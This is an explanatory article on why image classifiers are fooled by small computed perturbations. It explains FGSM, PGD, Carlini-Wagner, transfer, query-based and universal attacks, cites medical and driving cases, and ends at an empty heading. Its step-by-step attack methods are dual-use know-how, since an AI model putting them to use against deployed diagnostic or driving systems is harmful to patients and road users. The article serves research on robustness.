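# Why image classifiers fail under small added noise, in medical imaging and self-driving cars

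## How an image classifier works and what counts as small noise

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as a thousand kinds of object, or "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. On clear pictures the good ones are about as accurate as people, but they also make a kind of mistake that people don't. In the best-known case, GoogLeNet, an image network from Google, labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then shifted the pixels by a computed amount too small for a person to notice. GoogLeNet labelled the new picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the radiology review *Convolutional neural networks*, which reprints the images.

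Most noise doesn't do this. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, also used a panda photograph. They made many copies with heavy random noise, and the network labeled about one in a thousand "miniature poodle". Then they computed a change more than a thousand times smaller than that noise, and the network labeled the changed photograph "indri", a kind of lemur. These two results are easier to understand together once we know what the network computes and how the size of a change is measured.

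### From pixels to a label

A digital picture is a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 of them, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue brightness value. Image files usually store each value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, so they lose any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. The panda perturbation changed each value by 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's internal scale is about the smallest step an 8-bit file can store.

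The network passes these values through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple non-linear function to them. A convolutional network, the usual type for images, uses the same small set of weights across the whole image, so a pattern produces the same response wherever it appears. The last layer gives one score per class. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. The class with the highest probability becomes the label, and that probability is the "confidence" in the panda example. This confidence is a rescaled score, so 99.3% does not necessarily mean that the network is right 993 times in 1,000.

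Training uses a number called the loss to measure how wrong an answer is. The common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the true class. *A Deep Learning Approach for the Morphological Recognition of Reactive Lymphocytes*, for instance, uses it to train a classifier of blood cells. For the panda image, the network gave "panda" a probability of 57.7%, so the loss was 0.55. After the perturbation, the probability was at most 0.7%, so the loss was at least 4.96.

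The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, each showing how the loss would respond to a small change in one number. In training, those numbers are the weights. The training program computes the slopes, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with new images. The same calculation also works with the weights held fixed and the pixels free to change. It then gives 150,528 slopes, one per brightness value, and the sign of each slope shows whether making that value brighter or darker would raise the loss. The panda attack used these signs to change the image in a single small step that raised the loss. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that the method was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest possible change.

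### The decision boundary

Each image corresponds to one point in a space with 150,528 dimensions. The points that the network labels "panda" form a region, and the decision boundary is the surface where that region meets its neighbours and the two highest scores tie. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) describes an adversarial perturbation as shifting an image out of the decision region of its true class and into another.

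The margin is the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves that, for any classifier, a change to the picture can flip the label only if the margin is at most √2 times the straight-line distance that the scores move. With a top score of 8 and a runner-up of 5, the scores have to move by at least 3/√2, or about 2.1, to flip the label. So when an invisible change flips a confident answer, the network has turned a tiny movement among the pixels into a large movement among the scores. If the network never stretches a distance by more than a factor L, a change of size ε cannot flip the label as long as the margin exceeds √2 × L × ε, but L can be very large.

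Training may not be the reason the boundary is so close. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that in convolutional networks with random weights, before any training, one gradient step flips the answer with probability at least 95%. The size of that step is typically of the order of the image's length divided by the square root of its number of values. For a mid-grey picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that is about half a unit, multiplied by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The proof covers two-class networks of fixed depth whose width does not increase too much from one layer to the next, and it excludes ReLU, the non-linear function used in many image networks. The result therefore doesn't settle anything about a trained hospital model, but it makes it harder to attribute the problem entirely to bad training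 data.

### Detectors

A self-driving car needs more than one label per image, so it uses an object detector, which returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. A detector can fail in more ways than a classifier. It can miss a pedestrian, draw a box where there is no object, give an object the wrong label, or place a box too inaccurately to be useful.

The usual score, mean average precision (mAP), combines these failures into one number. A predicted box counts as correct if its label is right and it overlaps a real object's box enough. A common rule requires the shared area to be at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. The scorer goes down the list of predictions for one class, most confident first, and tracks precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects found so far. Average precision is precision averaged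 over the levels of recall, and mAP is the mean of average precision over all classes. A perfect detector gets 100%. An mAP of 60% does not mean that the detector finds 60% of pedestrians, and it is not comparable to a classifier's accuracy of 60%.

### Measuring the size of a change

Subtracting the original image from the altered one gives 150,528 differences, which a norm reduces to a single number measuring the size of the change. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute difference. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If every value changes by 1/255, the L-infinity norm is 1/255 and the L2 norm is √150,528 / 255, or about 1.52.

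| Change to a 224 by 224 colour image (values from 0 to 1) | L-infinity size | L2 size |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 at every value | 0.0039 | 1.52 |
| 4/255 at every value | 0.0157 | 6.09 |
| One black pixel turned white | 1 | 1.73 |
| Random noise with standard deviation 0.08 | about 0.36 | about 31 |

The size of a change to an image depends on the norm used to measure it. Suppose one change brightens every pixel of a 256-by-256 grayscale image by one level on a scale of 0 to 255, which is invisible, and another turns a single black pixel white. The two changes are nearly the same size by the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The second is 255 times larger by the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any one pixel.

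The last row is roughly the noise that Ford and colleagues added to their panda image. They give the noise's typical L2 size as 31.4. The "indri" change had an L2 size of 0.024. Spread evenly over the picture, that is about a sixtieth of one brightness step at each value, so saving the picture as an ordinary image file might erase a change this small.

The perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), is the largest change that a test allows. The images within the budget form a "norm ball" around the original. A budget is meaningful only when the norm and the pixel scale are known. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change within an L2 budget of 0.5 is far too small to see, but an L-infinity budget of 0.5 can turn any picture into a plain grey rectangle, since no value is more than 0.5 from the middle.

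Researchers use norms as a rough stand-in for whether a person would still give the same answer. Brightening a whole scan by 10/255 produces a change with an L2 size of about 15, yet no radiologist would change a diagnosis over it. Changes with a small norm can also be noticeable. In the experiments of *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026), the one-step method from the panda example left conspicuous artefacts on the X-rays, and projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method that takes many small steps, left visible patterns. The most effective attack used an image generator to alter the X-rays, and it also preserved their appearance best. For most of those images, the clinician's diagnosis stayed the same while the classifier's output changed substantially.

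### Corruption, attack and unfamiliar data

People use the word "noise" loosely for several problems. A corruption is a change to an image that isn't meant to mislead the model, such as sensor noise in low light, motion blur, fog or heavy compression. An adversarial perturbation is a small change computed to make the model give a wrong answer. A corruption can be much larger than an adversarial perturbation.

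A classifier can also fail when nobody has added anything to the image. For example, a model trained on one hospital's scans may be used with another hospital's scanner and patients, or a car trained in one city may have to recognize another city's road signs. In both cases, the data in use do not follow the distribution of the training data, which Mądry and Kolter's *Adversarial Robustness* treats as a basic limitation of the usual way of training and testing. The new hospital's scan has no "original" to subtract from it, so the change cannot be measured with a norm or capped by a budget. A model that handles added noise well may still do badly on such data.

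Ford and colleagues define the other two problems using the error set E, which is all the points in image space that the classifier gets wrong.

- Corruption robustness is P[x ∉ E] for an image x drawn at random from the corrupted images: the probability that a picture with this kind of corruption is classified correctly.
- Adversarial robustness is P[d(x, E) > ε] for a clean image x, where d(x, E) is the distance from x to the nearest error: the probability that a clean picture has no error within the budget.

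Suppose a test uses 1,000 photographs. If the classifier gets 900 right after random noise is added, its corruption robustness is about 0.9. If 300 of the clean photographs have no error within distance ε, its adversarial robustness is 0.3. Both numbers describe the same set of errors, E. Corruption robustness depends on how much of the noisy region the errors fill, and adversarial robustness depends on how close the nearest error is. Random samples are enough to estimate corruption robustness. Computing the exact distance to the nearest error is infeasible for a large network, so Ford and colleagues search with PGD and report the closest error they find, though a closer one may exist.

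Both definitions assume that the change doesn't alter the correct answer. That assumption is safe for a change of 1/255 per pixel, but less safe for fog thick enough to hide a pedestrian.

Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, prefer probabilistic robustness, which is measured for one image at a time. It is the share of random perturbations within a given radius of the image that leave the model's answer correct. They argue that it suits hospitals better than a worst-case measure because it captures how likely an error is, not just whether one exists. The two measures can differ greatly. Ford's panda could have a probabilistic robustness as high as 99.9% under heavy noise, yet it fails any worst-case test with an L2 budget of 0.024 or more. The probabilistic figure also depends on which random changes the tester chooses, and it provides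 little assurance where someone has a reason to cheat.

### Where the two lines of research began

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues discovered adversarial perturbations in deep networks and reported them in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest change, measured by L2 size, that would make the network choose that label, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. The search was approximate, but it found such a change for every sample on every network they studied. In their photograph tests, which used AlexNet, they got the network to label randomly chosen pictures "ostrich". The average change was 0.0065 per pixel value, less than two brightness steps.

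Szegedy and colleagues also compared computed changes with random noise on small images of handwritten digits. Computed changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%, while Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 made the digits hardly readable but still left 51% of them correctly classified. They concluded that a network which classifies a picture correctly can still misclassify images very close to it, contrary to what had seemed a reasonable assumption, and that these errors sit in "pockets" which random sampling rarely hits.

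Research on ordinary noise instead compared classifiers with people. In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, Dodge and Karam (2017) asked 15 online workers to sort photographs of dogs into ten breeds. The workers first studied clean examples. They then saw each test photograph with its heaviest blur or Gaussian noise, and saw a clearer version only after a wrong answer, so they could not rely on memory of the clean picture. The noise went up to a standard deviation of 200 because people in a pilot still did well at 100. Dodge and Karam ran the same test on three networks (VGG16, Inception v3 and ResNet-50).

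People and networks were roughly level on clean photographs, where the workers averaged 92.9% on the validation images, leaving out one who scored 8%. People did far better on distorted photographs. Extra training on noisy or blurred images narrowed the gap but didn't close it. People lost accuracy faster under blur, and networks faster under noise. They also made different mistakes. Under heavy distortion, the networks without the extra training classified most of the dogs as one or two breeds. The study was small, with 200 test photographs, and its networks are now about a decade old. Still, the networks' errors can't be explained simply by noise destroying the information, because enough remained for people to name the breed.

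Newer systems still have this problem. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) tested models that take both images and text, including GPT-5.4, on MRI scans, and allowed them to answer "UNSURE". When a perturbation changed GPT-5.4's answer, the model switched from one definite diagnosis to another. Qwen3-VL-32B switched to "UNSURE" more often. In one test that swapped the labels in the text, 67% of its changed answers on one type of scan were "UNSURE".

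## How the most damaging small perturbation is found

Random noise rarely fools a good classifier, because its thousands of small changes move the scores in different directions and mostly cancel out. An attacker chooses changes that all move the scores in the same direction. Goodfellow and colleagues, who made the panda image, worked out how to choose such changes for the simplest possible classifier, and many later methods build on their solution.

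### The linear argument

The simplest classifier has one layer and two classes. It multiplies each brightness value in the picture by a weight and adds the results to get the score w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. In this example, a positive score means "panda" and a negative score means "gibbon". Adding a perturbation η to the picture changes the score by w·η, whatever the picture shows.

Now suppose that no value may change by more than ε. Each value contributes to the score separately, so the attacker can choose each change independently. The attacker raises the score most by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative. This perturbation, η = ε · sign(w), raises the score by ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|). Reversing every sign lowers the score by the same amount.

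For a colour picture with 150,528 values, weights that all have a size of 0.01, and an ε of 1/255 (a single brightness step), the worst-case shift in the score is 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. A picture that started with a score of 3, which the usual two-class formula turns into a 95% probability of "panda", would end up with a score of −2.9 and a probability of about 5%.

Random noise of the same size independently adds or subtracts 1/255 at each value with equal probability. The resulting changes to the score partly cancel, and their sum typically grows only with the square root of the number of values, so the score shifts by about √150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or 0.015. The worst-case shift of 5.9 is √150,528, or about 388, times larger. For random noise to typically shift the score that much, it would have to change each value by about 1.5, but the full range from black to white is only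 1.

The worst-case shift grows with the number of inputs if the weights stay the same size. A 28 by 28 greyscale picture has 784 values, and with weights of the same size and the same budget, its worst-case shift is only 0.03. If the weights shrank in proportion as pictures got bigger, the shift would not grow.

For a linear classifier, the fast gradient sign method finds the most damaging perturbation within the budget, which limits how much each pixel can change. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on logistic regression, a linear model, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The model got 1.6% of the clean digits wrong and 99% of the altered ones. Each pixel could change by up to a quarter of the brightness range, which is easy to see, though people can still read the digits. The perturbation looks nothing like the difference between a 3 and a 7.

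### One step: the fast gradient sign method

A network with many layers has no single list of weights to take signs from. The gradient of the loss takes their place. For a small enough change, the loss rises by roughly η·∇ₓL, where ∇ₓL is the gradient with respect to the brightness values. This has the same form as w·η, so the same reasoning gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

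Here x is the original picture, y is its true label, and x′ is the altered picture. The attack needs one gradient calculation, which takes about as much computation as one training step on one image.

On handwritten digits, with the budget again at a quarter of the brightness range, Goodfellow and colleagues made a multi-layer network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. They also trained networks on digits with random noise up to the same limit. When that noise added or subtracted the full budget at random, the error rate under FGSM was still 86.2%. The linear argument explains why. A random perturbation has almost no effect along the most damaging direction, so training on such noise does little to make the network resistant to it.

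### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The gradient describes the slopes only at the original picture. As the picture changes, the slopes change too, and a value that the attack should have brightened at the start may need darkening later on. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. One step is

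xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

where xₜ is the picture after t steps, α is the step size and Π is the projection, which brings the picture back within the budget. The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original picture.
2. Calculate the gradient there and move every value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Reset any value that has moved more than ε from the original to the nearest allowed value, and keep all values within the valid brightness range.
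4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times. If time allows, start again from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

For example, a brightness value of 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, with a maximum change of 8, can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If it starts at 103, the step size is 2 and brightening increases the classifier's loss, the value rises to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. If changes elsewhere in the image then reverse the gradient's sign, the next step lowers the value to 106. FGSM would have moved it from 100 to 108 in a single step.

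Mądry and colleagues used these settings to attack a network they had trained to withstand PGD on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network classified 87.3% of the clean images correctly. Accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Testing with FGSM alone would have overestimated the network's robust accuracy by about ten percentage points. When the budget is small enough, the two attacks find similar images because the loss is close to linear within the region they search.

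PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst image. To test how far it might fall short, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images. The runs ended at widely separated points with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but accepted that isolated, more damaging points could exist. In small linear networks, PGD can be checked directly because the most damaging perturbation has an exact formula. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, compared this perturbation with the one PGD found. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.92 and 0.97. This is reassuring, but linear networks are the easiest case. Researchers who measure robustness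 now often use AutoAttack, which combines two versions of PGD with other attacks.

### Choosing the wrong label

The attacks described so far are untargeted, which means they succeed if the classifier returns any wrong label, such as anything except "stop" for a picture of a stop sign. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier returns a label that the attacker picked in advance, such as "yield". An attacker can make FGSM or PGD targeted by replacing the true label with the chosen one and stepping in the direction that lowers the loss.

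Targeted attacks are harder, and a single step is poorly suited to them. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested attacks on 1,000 photographs that Inception v3, a network with 1,000 classes, had labelled correctly. FGSM made the network mislabel every photograph, with an average budget of 0.004, about one brightness step. When they picked the target label at random, FGSM reached it for only 2% of the photographs, even though they tried different budgets. A version with many small steps reached the target for 99%, with an average budget of 0.01.

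### The smallest change that works

FGSM and PGD fix a budget and look for an error inside it. Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round: fix the wrong label and look for the smallest change that produces it. Szegedy and colleagues had done the same in 2013, but Carlini and Wagner found a formulation that is much easier to solve. For a target label t, their L2 attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

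where δ is the change to the picture and ‖δ‖² is the square of its L2 size. The function f is the highest score of any other label minus the score of t, with a floor at zero. If "stop" scores 8 and the target "yield" scores 5, f is 3, and it reaches zero when "yield" draws level. Lowering the floor below zero forces the attack to continue until "yield" leads by a set margin, which gives a more confident mistake.

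The constant c sets how much changing the label counts relative to keeping the picture unchanged. The attack fails to change the label if c is too small, and changes the picture more than necessary if c is too large. The program therefore tries successive values of c to approximate the smallest that works, running up to 10,000 gradient steps for each. It writes each new brightness value as ½(tanh v + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searches over v, so every pixel it produces is valid.

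The choice of f made a large difference. Szegedy and colleagues had used the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the final probabilities. When a network is very confident, small changes in the picture barely affect those probabilities but still affect the raw scores. Carlini and Wagner found that the slope of the cross-entropy loss averaged about a millionth near the original image and about a half near the adversarial one, so no single value of c works for the whole search.

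On Inception v3, the attack always succeeded. The average L2 size of the change was 0.32 for any wrong label, 0.96 for a random target, and 2.22 for the hardest of 100 sampled targets. Spread evenly over the roughly 268,000 values in an Inception image, a change of 0.96 would shift each value by about half a brightness step. The program therefore rounds the result to whole brightness levels, as an image file would, and if this undoes the attack, restores it by adjusting pixels one at a time.

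### Attacks without access to the model

All these methods need the gradient, and to calculate the gradient an attacker needs the network's weights. A hospital or a car maker is unlikely to hand those over. Attackers who lack them have several alternatives, which differ in what they require. (All of them edit the digital image. Attacks that use physical objects, such as stickers on road signs, need further steps.)

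| Attack | What the attacker must know or obtain |
|---|---|
| FGSM, PGD, Carlini and Wagner | The model's structure and weights, and how it prepares its images |
| Transfer from a similar model | Another model for the same task, or data to train one; no queries to the target |
| Transfer from a copy trained on the target's answers | A few sample images, and the target's labels for images of the attacker's choice |
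| Score-based queries | The target's confidence scores for many altered copies of the image |
| Decision-based queries | The target's labels for many altered copies of the image |
| Universal perturbation | Some model and a set of sample images beforehand; nothing about the image under attack |

A perturbation computed on one network often misleads another (this is called transfer), so an attacker can run PGD on a substitute and send the result to the real target. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) showed that the attacker doesn't need a labelled training set. The attacker starts with a few pictures, such as ten of each digit, and has the target label them. The attacker trains a substitute on those labels, then uses its gradient to alter each picture in the direction where the substitute's output changes fastest. The target labels the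 new pictures, and the process repeats. The collection doubles every round, so 100 pictures become 6,400 after six rounds. Querying the target with random noise didn't work, probably because noise looks nothing like the pictures the target was trained on.

Perturbations made this way misled a classifier hosted by MetaMind 84% of the time, one hosted by Amazon 96% and one hosted by Google 89%. The companies' automatic services had trained these classifiers for the researchers' accounts. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that Google's ready-made image recognition service is a different product, because Google trained it on its own large collection of data. The same paper describes an earlier attack on Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, in which the attackers computed targeted perturbations on several public networks at once,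 but only 18% of them transferred to Clarifai.

A perturbation transfers better the more closely the substitute resembles the target. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand PGD was 50.0% accurate under a direct seven-step attack. It was 64.2% accurate against perturbations computed on a separately trained copy. When the substitute had the same design but ordinary training, the network's accuracy was 86.0%, just over one point below its accuracy on clean images. A long search on the substitute can make the perturbation transfer less well, because it may exploit quirks that only the substitute has. In *Adaptive frequency interference*, Mi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe this as overfitting to the source model.

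An attacker who can see the target's confidence scores can estimate the gradient by changing the picture slightly, seeing how the scores change, and repeating. Changing one value at a time takes about 150,000 queries to estimate a single gradient for a 224 by 224 picture, and PGD needs many gradients. Practical attacks therefore search fewer directions. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) restricts the search to low frequencies, which are the broad, smooth variations in a picture. Random low-frequency changes flipped labels more readily than random changes to individual pixels, and they worked best with roughly the lowest eighth of the frequencies. For a 224 by 224 picture, keeping an eighth along each side leaves 2,352 values to search.

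If the target returns only a label, the attacker has no scores to compare. The attacker can instead start with a picture so heavily altered that the target gets it wrong, then move it towards the original in small steps, discarding any step that restores the right answer (Zarras, Kollarou and colleagues, 2025, *Testing the limits*). The final picture is close to the original but just on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

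*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) describes a search for a single pattern that changes the label a classifier gives to almost any photograph. The program tries the current pattern on each image in a set. If the label doesn't change, the program finds the smallest extra change that would change it, adds that to the pattern, and trims the result to stay within a size limit. It goes through the set several times, until the pattern changes the labels of enough images.

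For each network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed one pattern from 10,000 photographs and tested it on 50,000 others. Each pattern altered pixels by at most 10 brightness steps and changed between 78% and 94% of the labels, depending on the network. For GoogLeNet, even a pattern computed from 500 photographs changed more than 30% of the labels. The pattern for VGG-19 also changed between 54% and 74% of the labels on five other networks. An attacker could therefore compute a pattern on a public network and add it to pictures later without further calculation. Most of the altered images received one of a few labels, and the researchers suspect that these labels occupy unusually large regions of image space.

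### Matching the noise to the picture

Common attacks put much of their noise into high frequencies, according to *MANI-Pure* (2025), and natural pictures have relatively little there. This makes the noise look grainy and can help filters detect or remove it. JPEG compression, for example, discards fine detail.

Masatomo Yoshida and Masahiro Okuda of Doshisha University in Japan have developed an attack that avoids this mismatch, called Input-Frequency Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation (IFAP). According to the university's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026), IFAP first computes a perturbation from the model's gradient, as other attacks do. It then splits the perturbation into frequencies and reshapes it so that its strength at each frequency follows that of the picture, which means a picture of rough fabric gets rougher noise than a smooth picture does.

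Doshisha University reports that the altered pictures stay closer to the originals in structure and texture than those produced by earlier attacks, and that the perturbations better survive JPEG compression and blurring. The announcement includes no success rates, so it's hard to tell how large the advantage is. If the result holds up, a defence that removes high-frequency noise from images will look better against ordinary PGD than it would against an attacker who knows about the filter.

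### How well the linear explanation holds up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers, at a time when others blamed extreme non-linearity. Several observations support them. Their fast attack, FGSM, assumes linearity and works. When they moved an image of a digit further along the FGSM direction, the scores changed almost linearly and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range, which doesn't fit the isolated "pockets" that Szegedy and colleagues had described. In each of two datasets, Carlini and Wagner later moved 1,000 images in a straight line toward their adversarial versions, and the target class's score rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

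The explanation also helps account for transfer, in which a perturbation made for one network fools another. If the direction matters more than the exact point, a perturbation will work on any network whose gradient points roughly the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues compared a deep network with a simple linear classifier on images that misled both, and they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The agreement was 54.3% with a highly nonlinear network, whose units respond only near a stored template. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that linearity didn't explain all the shared mistakes.

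Taken strictly, though, the linear explanation is wrong. In a truly linear model, one step would be optimal, so twenty steps of PGD could not beat it. Mądry and colleagues also found successful perturbations that pointed against the gradient at the original image. In a linear model, these would have lowered the loss. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the explanation most directly. Networks with ReLU units consist of many linear pieces joined together, and this paper computes exactly where a straight line through image space crosses from one piece to the next. The path to an FGSM image crossed many pieces, and more densely than paths in random directions did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption.

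That conclusion seems too strong for the looser version of the argument. A score can cross many linear pieces and still rise at a fairly steady rate, as the correlations above 0.9 suggest, just as a road with many slight bends can still run roughly north. An attack works because thousands of small effects add up, and this requires only rough linearity.

A bigger gap is that the argument doesn't explain why training produces vulnerable weights. A classifier would resist the same attack if the sum of its absolute weights were small compared with its usual margin. Goodfellow and colleagues answer that designers choose nearly linear components because they are easy to train, and that ordinary training doesn't optimize for resistance to such changes. Daniely and Mehalel's proof for untrained networks suggests that some of the weakness exists before training. But random weights can't explain why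 attacks transfer between networks. Two networks with independent random weights should have unrelated gradients, so a perturbation computed on one would affect the other no more than random noise does. Whatever trained networks have in common must come from what they learn, and Stevinson and colleagues found that transfer between small artificial networks rose from 5% to 98% as their internal arrangements of features became more alike.

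## How errors in random noise are linked to adversarial errors

Ford and colleagues argue that a classifier's error rate on noisy copies of an image can be used to estimate the distance from the original to the error an attacker would find. Even if the classifier mislabels only one noisy copy of a scan in a hundred, they argue, the attacker's error is usually much closer to the original than the noisy copies are. The error rate measures how often random noise lands in the error set E, the set of images the classifier mislabels, while an attack searches for the point in E nearest the original.

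### The half-space formula

Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of an image's n values moves the image a distance of about σ√n, because the squared distance is a sum of n squares that average σ². With thousands of terms, the sum varies little relative to its size. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so for σ = 0.1 the typical distance is 5.54, and about 95% of noisy copies are between 5.40 and 5.68 from the original. The noisy copies therefore lie close to the surface of a sphere centered on the original image.

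A linear classifier has a flat decision boundary, and its errors fill everything on the far side, which is a half-space. Let d be the distance from the clean image to that boundary. A noisy copy becomes an error only if the noise moves it at least d straight towards the boundary. Only one component of the noise matters for this, and its standard deviation is σ however many dimensions there are. The error rate μ is the chance that this component exceeds d, so μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

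d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the distance d to the nearest error is 0.23. The noisy images are typically 5.54 away, about 24 times as far. Adding dimensions makes the noise longer but doesn't change d. In three dimensions, noise with the same σ would have a typical length of only 0.17, so an error at 0.23 would be unsurprising.

| Error rate in noise with σ = 0.1 | Distance to the nearest error | Typical noise length (5.54) divided by that distance |
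|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 43 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 18 |
| One in a million | 0.48 | 12 |
| One in a billion | 0.60 | 9 |

Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a billion increases the distance to the nearest error only from 0.23 to 0.60. Even for much heavier noise, with σ = 0.6, Ford and colleagues calculate that the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be more than 5 away. Random testing is therefore a poor way to rule out attacks. A tester who finds no error in 3,000 noisy copies can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 0.1%, but for a linear classifier this only implies that the boundary is more than 0.31 away.

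### Random, worst-case and partly random noise

Researchers compared random and worst-case noise before this formula was published. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) showed a clear difference between them for simple classifiers. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the theory to curved boundaries. If the boundary is flat enough, an image must move about √n times its distance to the boundary in a random direction before its label changes, the same ratio that the linear argument gives.

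The analysis also covers an attacker with partial control, who can freely combine m randomly chosen directions. The smallest change that fools the classifier is then about √(n/m) times the size of the worst-case change, where n is the number of values in the image. For a photograph of 150,528 values, an attacker who controls 1% of the dimensions needs a change only about 10 times the worst-case size, which may still be invisible, compared with about 388 times for a single random direction.

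The theorem applies only if the boundary is very flat. Fawzi and colleagues measure its curvature by the largest ball that fits on either side while touching the boundary. The distance from the image to the boundary, divided by that ball's radius, must be no more than about 0.2 × m/n. For a single random direction in a full-size photograph, this limit is about one in a million. They found the curvature too hard to estimate in so many dimensions, so they looked at two-dimensional slices. The boundaries in these slices looked nearly flat, except where the boundaries of different classes met.

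Their direct measurements are better evidence. They tested four combinations of network and dataset on 1,000 images each, with m between a quarter and a hundredth of the dimensions. The average change needed was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted change. They didn't make this comparison for smaller m, so it tests the purely random case less precisely. Separately, they restricted the perturbation to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in various sizes and positions. An invisible mixture of these words changed a photograph's label to "pineapple".

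Noise from a real camera or scanner may be correlated between pixels. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, showed that the ratio between random and worst-case noise then depends on how much of the noise falls along the direction that the classifier uses. Suppose all the noise in a full-size photograph is spread evenly over 1,500 directions. If the classifier's direction lies among them, the ratio drops from about 388 to about 39. Blotchy noise can therefore cause more errors than fine grain of the same L2 size, or fewer if the classifier ignores the directions the blotchy noise occupies.

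### Measured distances in trained networks

The half-space formula is exact only for a flat boundary, so Ford and colleagues checked it on neural networks. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to find the error closest to the clean image. They tested ordinary and noise-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On CIFAR-10, they also tested the network that Mądry and colleagues trained to withstand PGD.

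Most results lay close to the line the formula predicts. The network trained to withstand PGD deviated from it most, and its errors were further away than predicted. The search stopped at an L2 distance of 1, so the results don't include larger distances.

Individual images follow the formula less closely. In the panda example, where σ was 0.08, the formula predicts a distance of 0.246 to the nearest "miniature poodle" error, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. But the nearest "indri" error was only 0.024 away. If the "indri" region had a flat boundary at that distance, about 38% of the noisy copies would land in it. The error rate for one wrong label therefore doesn't give the distance to the nearest error overall.

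For a CIFAR-10 image that the network sometimes labelled "frog", Ford and colleagues report a predicted distance of 0.081 to an error, while the attack found one at 0.159. However, the error rate they state, 0.21% at σ = 0.04, gives a prediction of 0.115. An error rate of 2.1% would give 0.081, so a decimal point is probably misplaced. The error the attack found is further away than either prediction.

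Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial errors can be explained without assuming anything strange about the decision boundary. That seems right for the typical distances. But the formula starts from the error rate in noise, and it doesn't explain why a network misclassifies noisy pictures that people can still read.

### What the isoperimetric inequality proves

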